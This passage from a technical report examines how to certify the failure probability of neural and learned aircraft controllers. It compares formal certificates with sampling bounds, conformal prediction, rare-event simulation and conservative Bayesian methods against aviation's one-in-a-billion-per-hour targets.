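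An assessor should be suspicious of an improvement obtained so easily, because it depends on the noise behaving exactly as the model assumes. At ρ = 0.999999999, the danger level V is at least a billion on the unsafe set. If a gust that throws the aircraft straight off the runway has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per step, it adds at least 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁹, or 0.1, to the expected danger level at every step, while the level at the start is only 1. At ten steps a second, such a gust occurs about once in 32 years of continuous operation. The certificate depends on the gust's frequency, which no wind record could establish.

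The benchmarks of Badings and colleagues have no such gusts, because the noise follows a triangular distribution that peaks at zero and never exceeds a fixed maximum. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would exceed that maximum on about 1.4 per cent of steps.

In the easier linear system, the noise moves the first state variable by at most 0.01 per step, while the controller can move it by up to 0.45. The initial set extends to 0.25 on that variable, and the unsafe set begins at 1.4. A controller that pushes back with a tenth of its strength will always keep the state out of the unsafe set, so its true probability of failure is zero. The certified probability of 0.999999 measures what the verifier can prove, and we can infer very little from it about how the controller would perform on a harder task.

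The continuous-time papers use Brownian noise, which has no maximum but moves the state continuously, so the state can't jump across the safe set. Using this noise model is also an assumption about the tails. The noise can also carry a system out of the region its certificate covers. Neustroev and colleagues certify their pendulum on a bounded region of angles and speeds, but their unsafe set covers only two corners of that region, so the pendulum could leave elsewhere without counting as a failure. *Training with Hard Constraints* avoids this by surrounding the safe set with unsafe states.

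### More state variables

*Training with Hard Constraints* handled the most variables. Its method divides the state space into cells and calculates the largest amount by which the certificate could violate its conditions in each cell. Training reduces the total of these amounts, and when the total reaches zero, the certificate is valid without a separate check. During training, the program splits the worst cells and merges neighbours that satisfy the conditions comfortably.

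On geometric Brownian motion with two variables, this took 607 cells, while the method of Neustroev and colleagues took 92,911. With three variables the older method ran out of memory. The new one continued to five:

| State variables | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

A rigid aircraft has twelve state variables: three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. The last step in the table multiplied the number of cells by 5.6. If each further variable did the same, twelve variables would take nearly 60 billion cells. Engineers often reduce the number of variables by treating the axes of motion separately. The XV-15 model keeps only three, for longitudinal motion, so the assessor has to ask how the other nine behaved.

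Polynomial certificates need no grid, and their computing time grows more slowly with the number of variables. Mazouz and colleagues give the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree d in n variables as the binomial coefficient C(n + d, d). For degree 4, that is 15 coefficients with two variables and 1,820 with twelve. Computing time grows roughly with the cube of this number, so the larger problem takes nearly 2 million times as long. Their method also assumes polynomial dynamics and a polynomial controller. To use it on a neural controller, an analyst would first have to enclose the network's output between simpler functions, which loosens the bound.

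All the systems in the first table also give the controller the exact state. A real controller works from sensors, and the taxiing network from earlier sections works from a camera image of 8 by 16 pixels. Adding those pixels to the state would raise its dimension by 128. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoided this by using a table of measured error frequencies, but the certified figure then also depends on those measurements.

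The researchers chose the 0.95 threshold for the XV-15 in advance, and every simulated run of the finished controller succeeded. They suggest raising the threshold in stages, starting each new certificate from the previous one. But both continuous-time papers use ordinary certificates, so the steepness problem returns. The certificate has to rise from 1 to 20 to certify a success probability of 0.95, and would have to rise from 1 to a billion to certify a failure probability of one in a billion.

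### Rounding and solver error

A proof about probabilities of 10⁻⁹ also needs arithmetic that is accurate enough. In single precision, a number format that neural network software often uses, 0.999999999 rounds to exactly 1, so a program that calculates 1/(1 − ρ) with ρ = 0.999999999 divides by zero. Storing the failure probability itself, 10⁻⁹, avoids this problem. The problem could arise in practice, because Badings and colleagues wrote their program with JAX, a software library that uses single precision unless the user changes the setting.

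Logarithms also help with rounding errors. If rounding makes W appear 0.01 too high on the unsafe set, the true limit on failure probability is 1 per cent higher than the certified one, which hardly matters. Errors in the decrease condition are more dangerous because they compound at each step. If rounding hides a rise of one part in a million per step in the expected danger level, the limit rises by 0.1 per cent over 1,000 steps. Over 10 million steps, or about 12 days at ten steps a second, it could be multiplied by 22,000. A certificate with an unlimited horizon therefore needs a decrease larger than the rounding error at every state. Verifiers can guarantee this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

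Barrier and polynomial certificates have a worse version of the problem, because their terms are probabilities and they add up. An optimisation program typically stops when its conditions hold to within a tolerance such as 10⁻⁸. If the growth allowance β is too small by that amount, the error over an hour of 36,000 steps is

36,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁴

Even if a program reported a β of zero, the result would not support a failure probability below 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 360,000 times the catastrophic limit.

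Mazouz and colleagues note that without their slack terms, the smallest numerical disturbance would violate the condition on the unsafe set. They point to newer solvers with better numerical stability, and to methods that certify a solver's answer afterwards. They also consider logic-based solvers, which are numerically sound but scale poorly. When the claimed probability is very small, an assessor should ask for a check that accounts for all rounding in the final certificate, whatever software found it.

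### The gap in powers of ten

Every certificate in the first table has an unlimited horizon, so it bounds the probability of failure per run. The next table compares these bounds with the aviation limits for a large aircraft. The comparison assumes one run per flight and divides each bound by one hour, as the FAA does for conditions confined to one phase of flight. It also assumes that the controller alone may use up the whole limit, and that entering the unsafe set is a failure condition of the class in question. Each entry is the number of powers of ten by which the certified bound exceeds the limit.

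| Result | Limit on failure | Minor (10⁻³) | Major (10⁻⁵) | Hazardous (10⁻⁷) | Catastrophic (10⁻⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neustroev and colleagues, reaching the goal | 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Žikelić and colleagues, linear system | 0.067 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| *Training with Hard Constraints*, XV-15 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Badings and colleagues, planar robot and drone | 10⁻⁴ | Met | 1 | 3 | 5 |
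| Badings and colleagues, two-dimensional problems and triple integrator | 10⁻⁶ | Met | Met | 1 | 3 |

The certificates in the table that come closest to their safety targets cover only simple systems with bounded noise. The certified failure probability for the only aircraft is nearly eight orders of magnitude above the limit for catastrophic failures.

If the controller is allotted only three tenths of the limit, as in the earlier fault tree, each gap grows by about half a power of ten. Continuous use widens the gap much more. If the pendulum's time step of 0.05 is in seconds, an hour has 72,000 steps. A run can be as short as one step, so a controller that starts a new run from the initial set whenever the last one ends could complete 72,000 runs in an hour. The limit of 10⁻⁶ per run then allows up to 0.072 expected failures per hour, which is 7.9 powers of ten above the catastrophic limit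 instead of three.

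## Confidence and probability in bounds from samples

Each certificate in those tables proves one number about a model. Engineers who test a controller, or who fit a certificate to data, get two numbers, as in "with confidence 99.9 per cent, the failure probability is at most 1 per cent". The 1 per cent limits the fraction of future runs that will fail in the long term. The 99.9 per cent is the probability, over the random draw of the sample, that the resulting limit is true. The confidence is needed because an unlucky sample of runs can make a poor controller look good.

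The usual symbols are ε for the limit on failure probability and 1 − β for the confidence. These symbols are unrelated to the ε of a supermartingale certificate and the β of a barrier certificate. *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization for Automated Controller Tuning with Probabilistic Performance Guarantees* (2020) calls the limit and the confidence "two levels of probability" and notes that users often set β to practically zero, with 10⁻⁶ as a common default.

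### The zero-failure rule

The simplest statement of this kind comes from running the controller n times and seeing no failures. Let p be its true failure probability. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a controller with p above ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. So if n is large enough that

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ β

then a controller that misses the limit has a probability of at most β of passing the test. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − ε) is negative, gives

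n ≥ ln(β) / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, this is 6.908/0.01005, or 687.3, so the engineers need 688 clean runs. Other combinations need very different numbers:

| Limit on failure, ε | Confidence, 1 − β | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 688 |
| 0.01 | 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 2,062 |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 69,075 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% | 6.9 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 20.7 billion |

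For small ε, the rule requires roughly n = ln(1/β)/ε runs. Raising the confidence from 99.9 per cent to 1 − 10⁻⁹ makes β a million times smaller but only triples the number of runs, because n grows with the logarithm of 1/β. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 10⁻⁹ multiplies the number of runs by about ten million. Very high confidence therefore requires relatively few extra runs, and an assessor cannot infer from it whether ε is small enough.

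If some runs fail, the test can still support a limit on the failure probability, but a weaker one for the same number of runs. Keeping the same ε and β while allowing one failure takes 920 runs instead of 688. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) gives an example with 10 failures in 100 runs and β = 10⁻⁶. The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives an upper limit of 30.45 per cent, and the simpler Chernoff bound gives 36.28 per cent.

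The engineers have to choose the test before they see the results. Suppose they plan 688 runs, see one failure, and then extend the test to 920 runs. The extension gives a controller with a failure probability of exactly 1 per cent a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 0.001 to about 0.0017.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out further conditions for using this mathematics. The testers must detect every failure, and the distribution of inputs in service must be identical, not merely similar, to the distribution in the test. For example, some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If this combination never occurred in the test but occurs now and then in service, the tested failure rate is worthless, even if the inputs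 are otherwise the same. They also describe software whose developer was sure that it did not depend on satellite navigation, but which soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

A sampled failure rate is also an average over the starting states in the sample, so it can be low even if the controller always fails from some rare starting state. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out that guarantees of this type limit the rate of violations over a distribution of runs and need not account for the worst case.

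### Misreading the two numbers

A controller that fails once in 1,000 runs would complete 688 runs without a failure about half the time. The 688 clean runs therefore don't support a failure probability of one in 100,000, the figure obtained by multiplying 0.001 by 0.01.

The controller has one fixed failure probability, so multiplying the confidence, 0.999, by the safety bound, 0.99, to get 0.989 does not give its probability of safety either. Each run is safe with probability at least 0.99 if the limit is true, but that probability could be 0.98 or 0.5 if the limit is false, and we cannot tell from the test results which case applies.

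The probability that this controller meets the limit also depends on how good the candidates were before the test, so it need not be 99.9 per cent even when the confidence is. Suppose a company tests 100,000 poor controllers, each with a failure probability just over 1 per cent, and 100 perfect ones. About 99 of the poor controllers pass by luck and all the perfect ones pass, so about half of the controllers that pass exceed the limit. Ladkin and Littlewood explain 95 per cent confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the requirement holds. This is common shorthand, but it is strictly justified only with some assumption about the quality of the candidates.

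Repeated testing causes a related problem. If a team trains 20 controllers that all have a failure probability of 1 per cent and gives each one the 688-run test, the chance that at least one passes is about 2 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a single controller. To keep the overall β at 0.001, the team would have to set β to 0.00005 for each test, which takes 986 runs per controller. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) raises the same objection to an earlier method of certifying systems from data, which used the full β at several stages of one argument, so the probability of an error at some stage could exceed β.

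### Certificates fitted to samples

The zero-failure rule requires fresh runs that were not used to design the system they test. The scenario approach gives a similar guarantee for a solution fitted to the sample itself. The analyst draws N random cases, called scenarios, and finds the best solution that satisfies a constraint in all of them. The constraint must be convex in the quantities the analyst adjusts, which roughly means that any weighted average of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable.

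With enough adjustable quantities, a solution can satisfy every sampled case and still violate the constraint between them, so the method demands extra samples for each one. *Training with Hard Constraints*, which certified the tilt-rotor in the previous section, also has a sampling method, and it uses the formula

N ≥ 2(ln(1/β) + d)/ε

where d is the number of adjustable weights. With 50 weights, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, N is 11,382, or about 17 times as many as the zero-failure rule needs. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, which is the method's great attraction.

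*Training with Hard Constraints* applies this to neural certificates. The program first trains the whole certificate normally, then freezes every layer except the last and adjusts the last layer until the certificate's conditions hold at all the sampled states. Every case study needed this adjustment, because the certificate violated a condition at one or more samples after normal training. For an inverted pendulum with a neural controller, a million samples gave in 30 seconds a certified reach-avoid probability of 0.997, with ε = 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ and confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. For geometric Brownian motion with ten variables, twice as many as the grid method could handle, the certified probability was 0.999994, with ε = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

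Here, ε limits the fraction of states, under the sampling distribution, where the certificate's conditions may not hold, not the fraction of runs that fail. A run may pass through those states often, or even settle in them. The 0.997 follows only if the conditions hold in those states too, so the sum of 0.003 and 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ is not a limit on the probability of failure.

In many dimensions, a small fraction of the volume can also cover a wide region. With uniform sampling in two dimensions, a square containing 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ of the volume is less than 1 per cent as wide as the state space. In ten dimensions, a box containing 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ of the volume could span 41 per cent of the range of every variable.

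Other methods sample the disturbances instead of the states. These have a difficulty of their own, which *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) explains. A guarantee that holds with confidence 1 − β at any one state chosen in advance does not extend to a run of many steps, because the run visits states that nobody chose in advance. The paper therefore uses the scenario approach to get a guarantee that holds at all states together, for a single draw of the data, and extends it step by step along the run. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) reaches an unlimited horizon by adding a target set that the system never leaves once inside. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to β and "approximately" to ε.)

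### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction requires neither a model nor convexity. It gives each run a score and compares a new run's score with those of earlier runs. For a controller, the score can be the safety margin, the closest the run came to the unsafe set. Suppose engineers record the margins of 999 runs, and the smallest is 0.4 metres. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its margin is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so the probability that it is the smallest, and therefore the most the probability of reaching the unsafe set can be, is 1 in 1,000.

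This argument gives a single probability, while the zero-failure rule gives a limit and a confidence level. The 1 in 1,000 is an average over both the draw of the 999 runs and the new run, which statisticians call a marginal guarantee. For the particular 999 runs that the engineers have, the probability that a new margin falls below 0.4 metres may be higher. In about 37 per cent of draws, a new margin has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling below the smallest recorded one. The zero-failure rule, applied to the same clean runs, gives a limit of 6.9 in 1,000 with 99.9 per cent confidence. Both statements are correct, but a reader who saw only the 1 in 1,000 and the 6.9 in 1,000 would think they came from different controllers.

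The difference also appears in experiments. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, used 100 runs to calculate regions that should contain a new run with probability 95 per cent, then repeated the calculation with 1,000 new datasets. With the marginal method, the true probability fell below 95 per cent in 44.2 per cent of the repeats, close to the 43.6 per cent that theory predicts. A version with 95 per cent confidence fell short in 3.7 per cent of repeats. This version sets its threshold at the second-largest score instead of the fifth-largest, which made the volume of the final region 27 per cent larger. With 5,000 runs, the increase was 3 per cent.

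In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) apply conformal prediction to neural controllers. One network estimates how safe the system would be under a learned safe controller, and a filter switches to that controller when the estimate gets too low. They first use conformal prediction to correct the network's tendency to overestimate safety. The runs used for this correction came from a filter with a different switching rule, so they acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold for the corrected filter. They therefore run the finished system from new starting states, record the smallest margin in each run, and get a guarantee that covers whole runs of that system.

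Huang and colleagues measured how much a change of controller can affect the share of new runs that calibrated regions contain. Regions calibrated directly on the observed states contained 97.7 per cent of new runs under the original conditions, but 11.3 per cent with different starting points and inputs chosen to push the system towards its limits. Huang and colleagues propose calibrating the errors of a predictive model instead, because these depend much less on the controller. The resulting regions still contained nearly every run under the changed conditions.

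Papers use different terms, so an assessor has to check what each number means. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses the same ranking argument to give a reach-avoid guarantee for neural controllers, and calls the guarantee's probability a "confidence level". In this report's terms, that number is the marginal probability that a new run succeeds, and the guarantee has no separate confidence.

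### The overall chance of failure

When the engineers have built a controller or certificate from data, its failure probability depends on the data they happened to draw. With probability at least 1 − β, the draw was good and a run fails with probability at most ε. Otherwise, the guarantee places no limit on the failure probability, which could be as high as 1. Over both the draw and the run,

Pr[failure] ≤ (1 − β) × ε + β × 1 ≤ ε + β

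For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the limit is 0.011. The corresponding lower limit on safety is 0.999 × 0.99, which gives the 0.989 from earlier. This figure describes the whole procedure of collecting data, building a controller and running it once, before anyone has seen the data.

For aviation targets, β can easily dominate this sum. With ε = 10⁻⁹ and the common default of β = 10⁻⁶, the overall limit is about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times ε. Lowering β to 10⁻⁹ takes only 50% more samples under the zero-failure rule, so there is little reason not to do it.

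A bad draw affects every aircraft that carries the controller. Over a million landings with ε = 10⁻⁹ and β = 10⁻⁶, the probability of at least one failure is at most about 0.001 from chance failures in service plus 0.000001 from a bad draw. But the expected number of failures could be as high as about 1, because a bad draw could in principle make all million landings fail. Aviation's average probability per flight hour is an expected number of failures divided by hours, so the cautious choice is to add β to ε before converting to a per-hour figure.

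In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) rank a guarantee with both ε and β below one that limits the failure probability outright. But they propose the weaker guarantee as the realistic aim for systems with learned components, because they see no practical way to get tight limits of the stronger kind.

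### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour at 95 per cent confidence, the zero-failure rule requires three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying continuously would need about 340,000 years. The 1,115 Boeing 787s mentioned in the first section, which together fly about 3.3 million hours a year, would need about 900 years. In general, according to Ladkin and Littlewood, a limit of 10⁻ˣ per hour requires 3 × 10ˣ hours without a failure for 95 per cent confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ for 99 per cent.

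Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in the early 1990s, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour and means one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average. They wanted a test that would reject a system this good at most 5 per cent of the time and accept one ten times worse at most 1 per cent of the time. Such a test has to run until the third failure, which would take 342 years on average with 10,000 copies of the system running at once, or 34 years for the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

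Butler and Finelli also considered whether redundancy avoids this problem. If three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails on one input in a million, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion, provided the programs fail independently. But checking for independence takes as much testing as checking the system. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is about 10⁻⁷. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

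Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by calculating what an observer should believe after a test. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, they should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to the next t hours being failure-free. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50:50, and the chance of a failure in the next hour is about 1 in 1,000. Reducing that hourly chance to one in a billion takes about a billion failure-free hours. An observer who has only 1,000 hours of testing and wants an even chance of a million more must, in effect, have believed the system was that reliable before testing began. That belief needs other evidence, such as operating experience with similar systems.

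Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed the replies and rejected two conclusions that engineers had drawn. Some had concluded that probabilities are no use for design faults, and that asking for them wastes effort and encourages self-deception. Others had concluded that, since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators were right to approve software by checking how its developers worked. But it is uncertain which working practices make accidents rare enough, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is the natural language for debating that question. They consider it useful to know when the calculation shows little ground for confidence before a system enters service. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can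 afford.

Another reply is to change the system's architecture. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that an assessor usually cannot know a system's true failure probability, but a suitable architecture gives a simple formula for what the evidence supports. Littlewood and Rushby's design has two channels, one of which is "possibly perfect", meaning it may contain no faults. A neural network is a poor candidate for that channel because, as Bensalem and colleagues observe, its failures are too easy to find.

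A certificate avoids the need for billions of test hours because its proof covers every run of the model. But when the model's own probabilities are estimated from data, their accuracy still depends on how much data was collected. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured their taxiing network's errors on 11,108 images. If some type of error never appeared among them, and the images were independent, the zero-failure rule at 95 per cent confidence excludes only frequencies above about 1 in 3,700. A certificate that gives this error a probability of zero may therefore have much weaker support than its certified figure suggests.

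### Simulating rare failures

Faster computers have changed part of this argument. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a landing controller fails at most 2.5 times in a billion landings requires 1.2 billion landings without a failure. If each landing takes one second to simulate, 10,000 processors can run them all in 33 hours. Two techniques reduce the computation much further by focusing on runs that come close to failure.

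Importance sampling makes dangerous disturbances more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose an aircraft leaves the runway only if a gust exceeds six standard deviations to the right, and gusts follow a Gaussian distribution. The probability is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The analyst moves the centre of the simulated distribution to six standard deviations, so about half the runs fail. Each failed run then counts only as much as its real rarity deserves:

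weight = (probability density of the gust in reality) / (probability density in the simulation)

A gust of six standard deviations has a weight of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and stronger gusts have smaller weights. The total weight of the failed runs, divided by the number of runs, estimates the true failure probability, because the weights cancel the factor that made each gust more common. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 8 per cent of the failure probability. Ordinary simulation would need about 150 billion runs to be as accurate.

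The analyst has to know roughly how the system fails. If equally strong gusts to the left also push the aircraft off the runway, the true probability is twice as high, but the shifted simulation will almost never produce such gusts. Its estimate will be half the true probability, with the same small standard error, and the analyst will see nothing wrong in the results.

Multilevel splitting leaves the disturbances alone and copies the promising runs. The analyst chooses a series of levels between normal operation and failure, such as increasing distances from the centreline. Of 1,000 simulated runs, perhaps 100 reach the first level. The program restarts 1,000 runs from the states those 100 had reached, counts how many get to the next level, and repeats this until some runs fail. The failure probability is the product of the fractions. With nine levels, each reached by a tenth of the runs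 from the level before, the product is

0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹

from only 9,000 partial runs. In the ideal case, the standard error is about 28 per cent, for which ordinary simulation would need 12 billion runs. A supermartingale certificate's danger level V would be a natural way to define the levels. The method works badly when failure comes without warning, as with a single gust that throws the aircraft off the runway from the centreline, because there are no intermediate levels to reach. Researchers have also used splitting on neural networks directly. Bensalem and colleagues cite work that estimates how often small changes to an input make a network give a wrong answer.

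Both techniques estimate how often the controller fails in the simulator. In the gust example, suppose real gusts have a standard deviation 10 per cent larger than the simulated ones. The true failure probability is then about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, 25 times higher than in the simulator, and running more simulations would only make the estimate of the simulator's failure probability more precise. Littlewood and Strigini note that when simulated tests become easy to run, doubts about the test equipment start to matter more than the number of runs. One such doubt is whether the program that checks each run detects every failure. For controllers that use cameras, the simulated images are a further source of error, and Bensalem and colleagues warn that an image can look photo-realistic and still differ from a real one.

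## Adding doubt about the model

Like a simulation, a certificate describes only its model, so an assessor who wants a failure probability for the real aircraft has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong.

Let y be the certified limit on the probability of failure per episode. Let x be the model doubt, the probability the assessor gives to the model being wrong in a way that puts the real failure probability above y. If the model is right, an episode fails with probability at most y. If it is wrong, the certificate sets no limit, and the probability could be as high as 1. So

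Pr[failure] ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) derived this bound in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. With y = 10⁻⁶ and x = 10⁻³, the result is about 0.001001, and the doubt contributes a thousand times as much as the certificate. Improving the certificate to y = 10⁻⁹ would lower the total by only 0.1 per cent. The formula resembles the earlier one for sampled bounds, with x in place of β. Engineers can reduce β by collecting more samples, but further proofs about the same model do not reduce x.

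Bishop and colleagues were thinking of a real case, the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. The reactor's main protection system relied on software, and the original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and a review of the plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough. At one stage people seemed to argue that because they were reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, they could claim 10⁻³ and treat it as true. Under the formula, a total of 10⁻³ with y = 10⁻⁴ requires x to be at most 0.0009, so the experts would have had to be at least 99.91 per cent confident of the stronger claim, which is much more than most people mean by "reasonably confident".

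### What failure-free episodes add

The same paper introduced conservative Bayesian inference, a way to combine such beliefs with operating experience. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a prior, a complete probability distribution over the controller's real failure probability, and updates it as evidence arrives. Few people can justify a complete distribution. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 99.9 per cent sure that the failure probability is at most y". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

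Before any experience, the worst prior puts probability 1 − x on a failure probability of exactly y, and x on certain failure, which gives x + y − xy. Now suppose the controller completes n episodes without failing. A controller with failure probability p does this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so Bayes' theorem multiplies the belief in each p by that amount and rescales the total to 1. A single success rules out certain failure, so the old worst prior is no longer the worst. Bishop and colleagues proved that the new one also has two points: 1 − x stays at y, and x moves to some value z between y and 1. The failure probability of the next episode is then

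[(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿy + x(1 − z)ⁿz] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ]

To find the worst z, subtract y and write u for (z − y)/(1 − y). The powers of 1 − y cancel, and the excess over y is

(1 − y) × x × u(1 − u)ⁿ / [1 − x + x(1 − u)ⁿ]

The term u(1 − u)ⁿ is largest at u = 1/(n + 1), and it never exceeds 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. Hence

Pr[next episode fails] ≤ y + x / [(1 − x)·e·n] ≈ y + x/(e·n)

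For x = 10⁻³ and n = 10,000, the doubt adds about 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ to the total. With y = 10⁻⁶, the total falls from 0.001001 to 1.04 × 10⁻⁶.

The worst case is now a controller that fails about once in 10,000 episodes, because a much worse one would almost certainly have failed during the test and a much better one would be unlikely to fail in the next episode. Such a controller passes all 10,000 test episodes with a probability of about 1/e, or 37 per cent. The doubt's contribution to the failure probability is roughly the product of the original doubt (10⁻³), the chance of passing the test (0.37) and the controller's failure probability per episode (10⁻⁴).

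The longer formula holds for any y and x and any n of at least 1, but the shorter one is accurate only when x is small and n is fairly large. For y = 0.0005, x = 0.01 and 50 clean demands, Bishop and colleagues calculate an exact bound of 0.000573, and the short formula gives 0.000574. After a single demand, the short formula gives 0.0042, far above the exact 0.0030. With x = 0.1 and 50 demands, it gives 0.00124, slightly below the exact 0.00128, so an assessor with substantial doubt should keep the factor 1 − x.

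The next table gives the total for a certificate with y = 10⁻⁶:

| Failure-free episodes | x = 0.1 | x = 0.01 | x = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ |

These are probabilities per episode, and the assessor converts the total to a rate per flight hour only after adding the doubt.

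With x = 10⁻³, reducing the doubt's share to 10⁻⁹ takes about 368,000 clean episodes, compared with three billion for a test that assumes no prior belief and aims for 95 per cent confidence. Most of that reduction comes from the assessor's prior belief, not the test. Salako and Muhammad (2025) concede in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that, for ultra-high reliability, the few beliefs the assessor states will strongly influence the result. The certified y must also be below 10⁻⁹, because no number of successes can bring this bound below y.

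The episodes have to meet the same conditions as the test runs in the zero-failure rule. Runs in a simulator built on the certificate's own model do not count towards n, because they share its errors. Ten thousand landings at one dry airport provide similarly weak evidence about wet runways. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result. Two papers from 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to cover doubt about independence.

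### The probability of perfection

After a billion clean landings, the bound for a certificate with y = 10⁻⁶ would still be 10⁻⁶, because the worst-case prior concentrates all the probability that the model is correct at a failure probability of exactly y. By then most assessors would think the controller far better than that. Bishop and colleagues address this by letting the assessor also state a probability that the system never fails. With y = 0.0005, x = 0.01 and 1,000 clean demands, their bound is 0.000504. If the assessor also gives a probability of 0.9 that the system never fails, the bound drops to 0.000032.

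Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) call this the probability of perfection in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*. Its advantage is that it does not fall as the number of demands grows. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 demands, a system needs a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per demand, and for 10,000 demands it needs about 10⁻⁶. But someone who is 99 per cent sure that the system is perfect can be at least 99 per cent sure that it will survive any number of demands.

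In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) apply this to aviation. The verbal definition behind the 10⁻⁹ target is that the condition should not occur in the life of all aircraft of a type. They argue that 90 per cent confidence that the software has no catastrophic faults is enough by itself to satisfy this definition. But few people would accept the aircraft if the remaining 10 per cent chance could mean software that fails on one flight in a hundred, so the assessor also needs some evidence that the software would fail rarely if it did have such faults.

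Operating experience can supply it. Suppose a fleet completes a year without a failure and will fly the same amount next year. Let θ be the prior probability of perfection and s the probability that an imperfect controller gets the fleet through one such year. The probability of a second clean year is

[θ + (1 − θ)s²] / [θ + (1 − θ)s]

Nobody knows s, so the assessor uses the value that makes this probability smallest. For θ = 0.9, the worst s is 0.49, which gives a guaranteed probability of 0.974. For θ = 0.5, the guaranteed probability is 0.83. As the prediction covers more years, the guaranteed probability falls towards θ.

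Strigini and Povyakalo count a flaw as a fault only if it would violate the safety requirements in use, so a neural controller that misreads some images but never leaves the runway is perfect in their sense. Some certificates directly support a claim of perfection. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that their taxiing aircraft stays on the runway for every image their model can produce. If an assessor gives probability x to that model being wrong, the probability of perfection is at least 1 − x.

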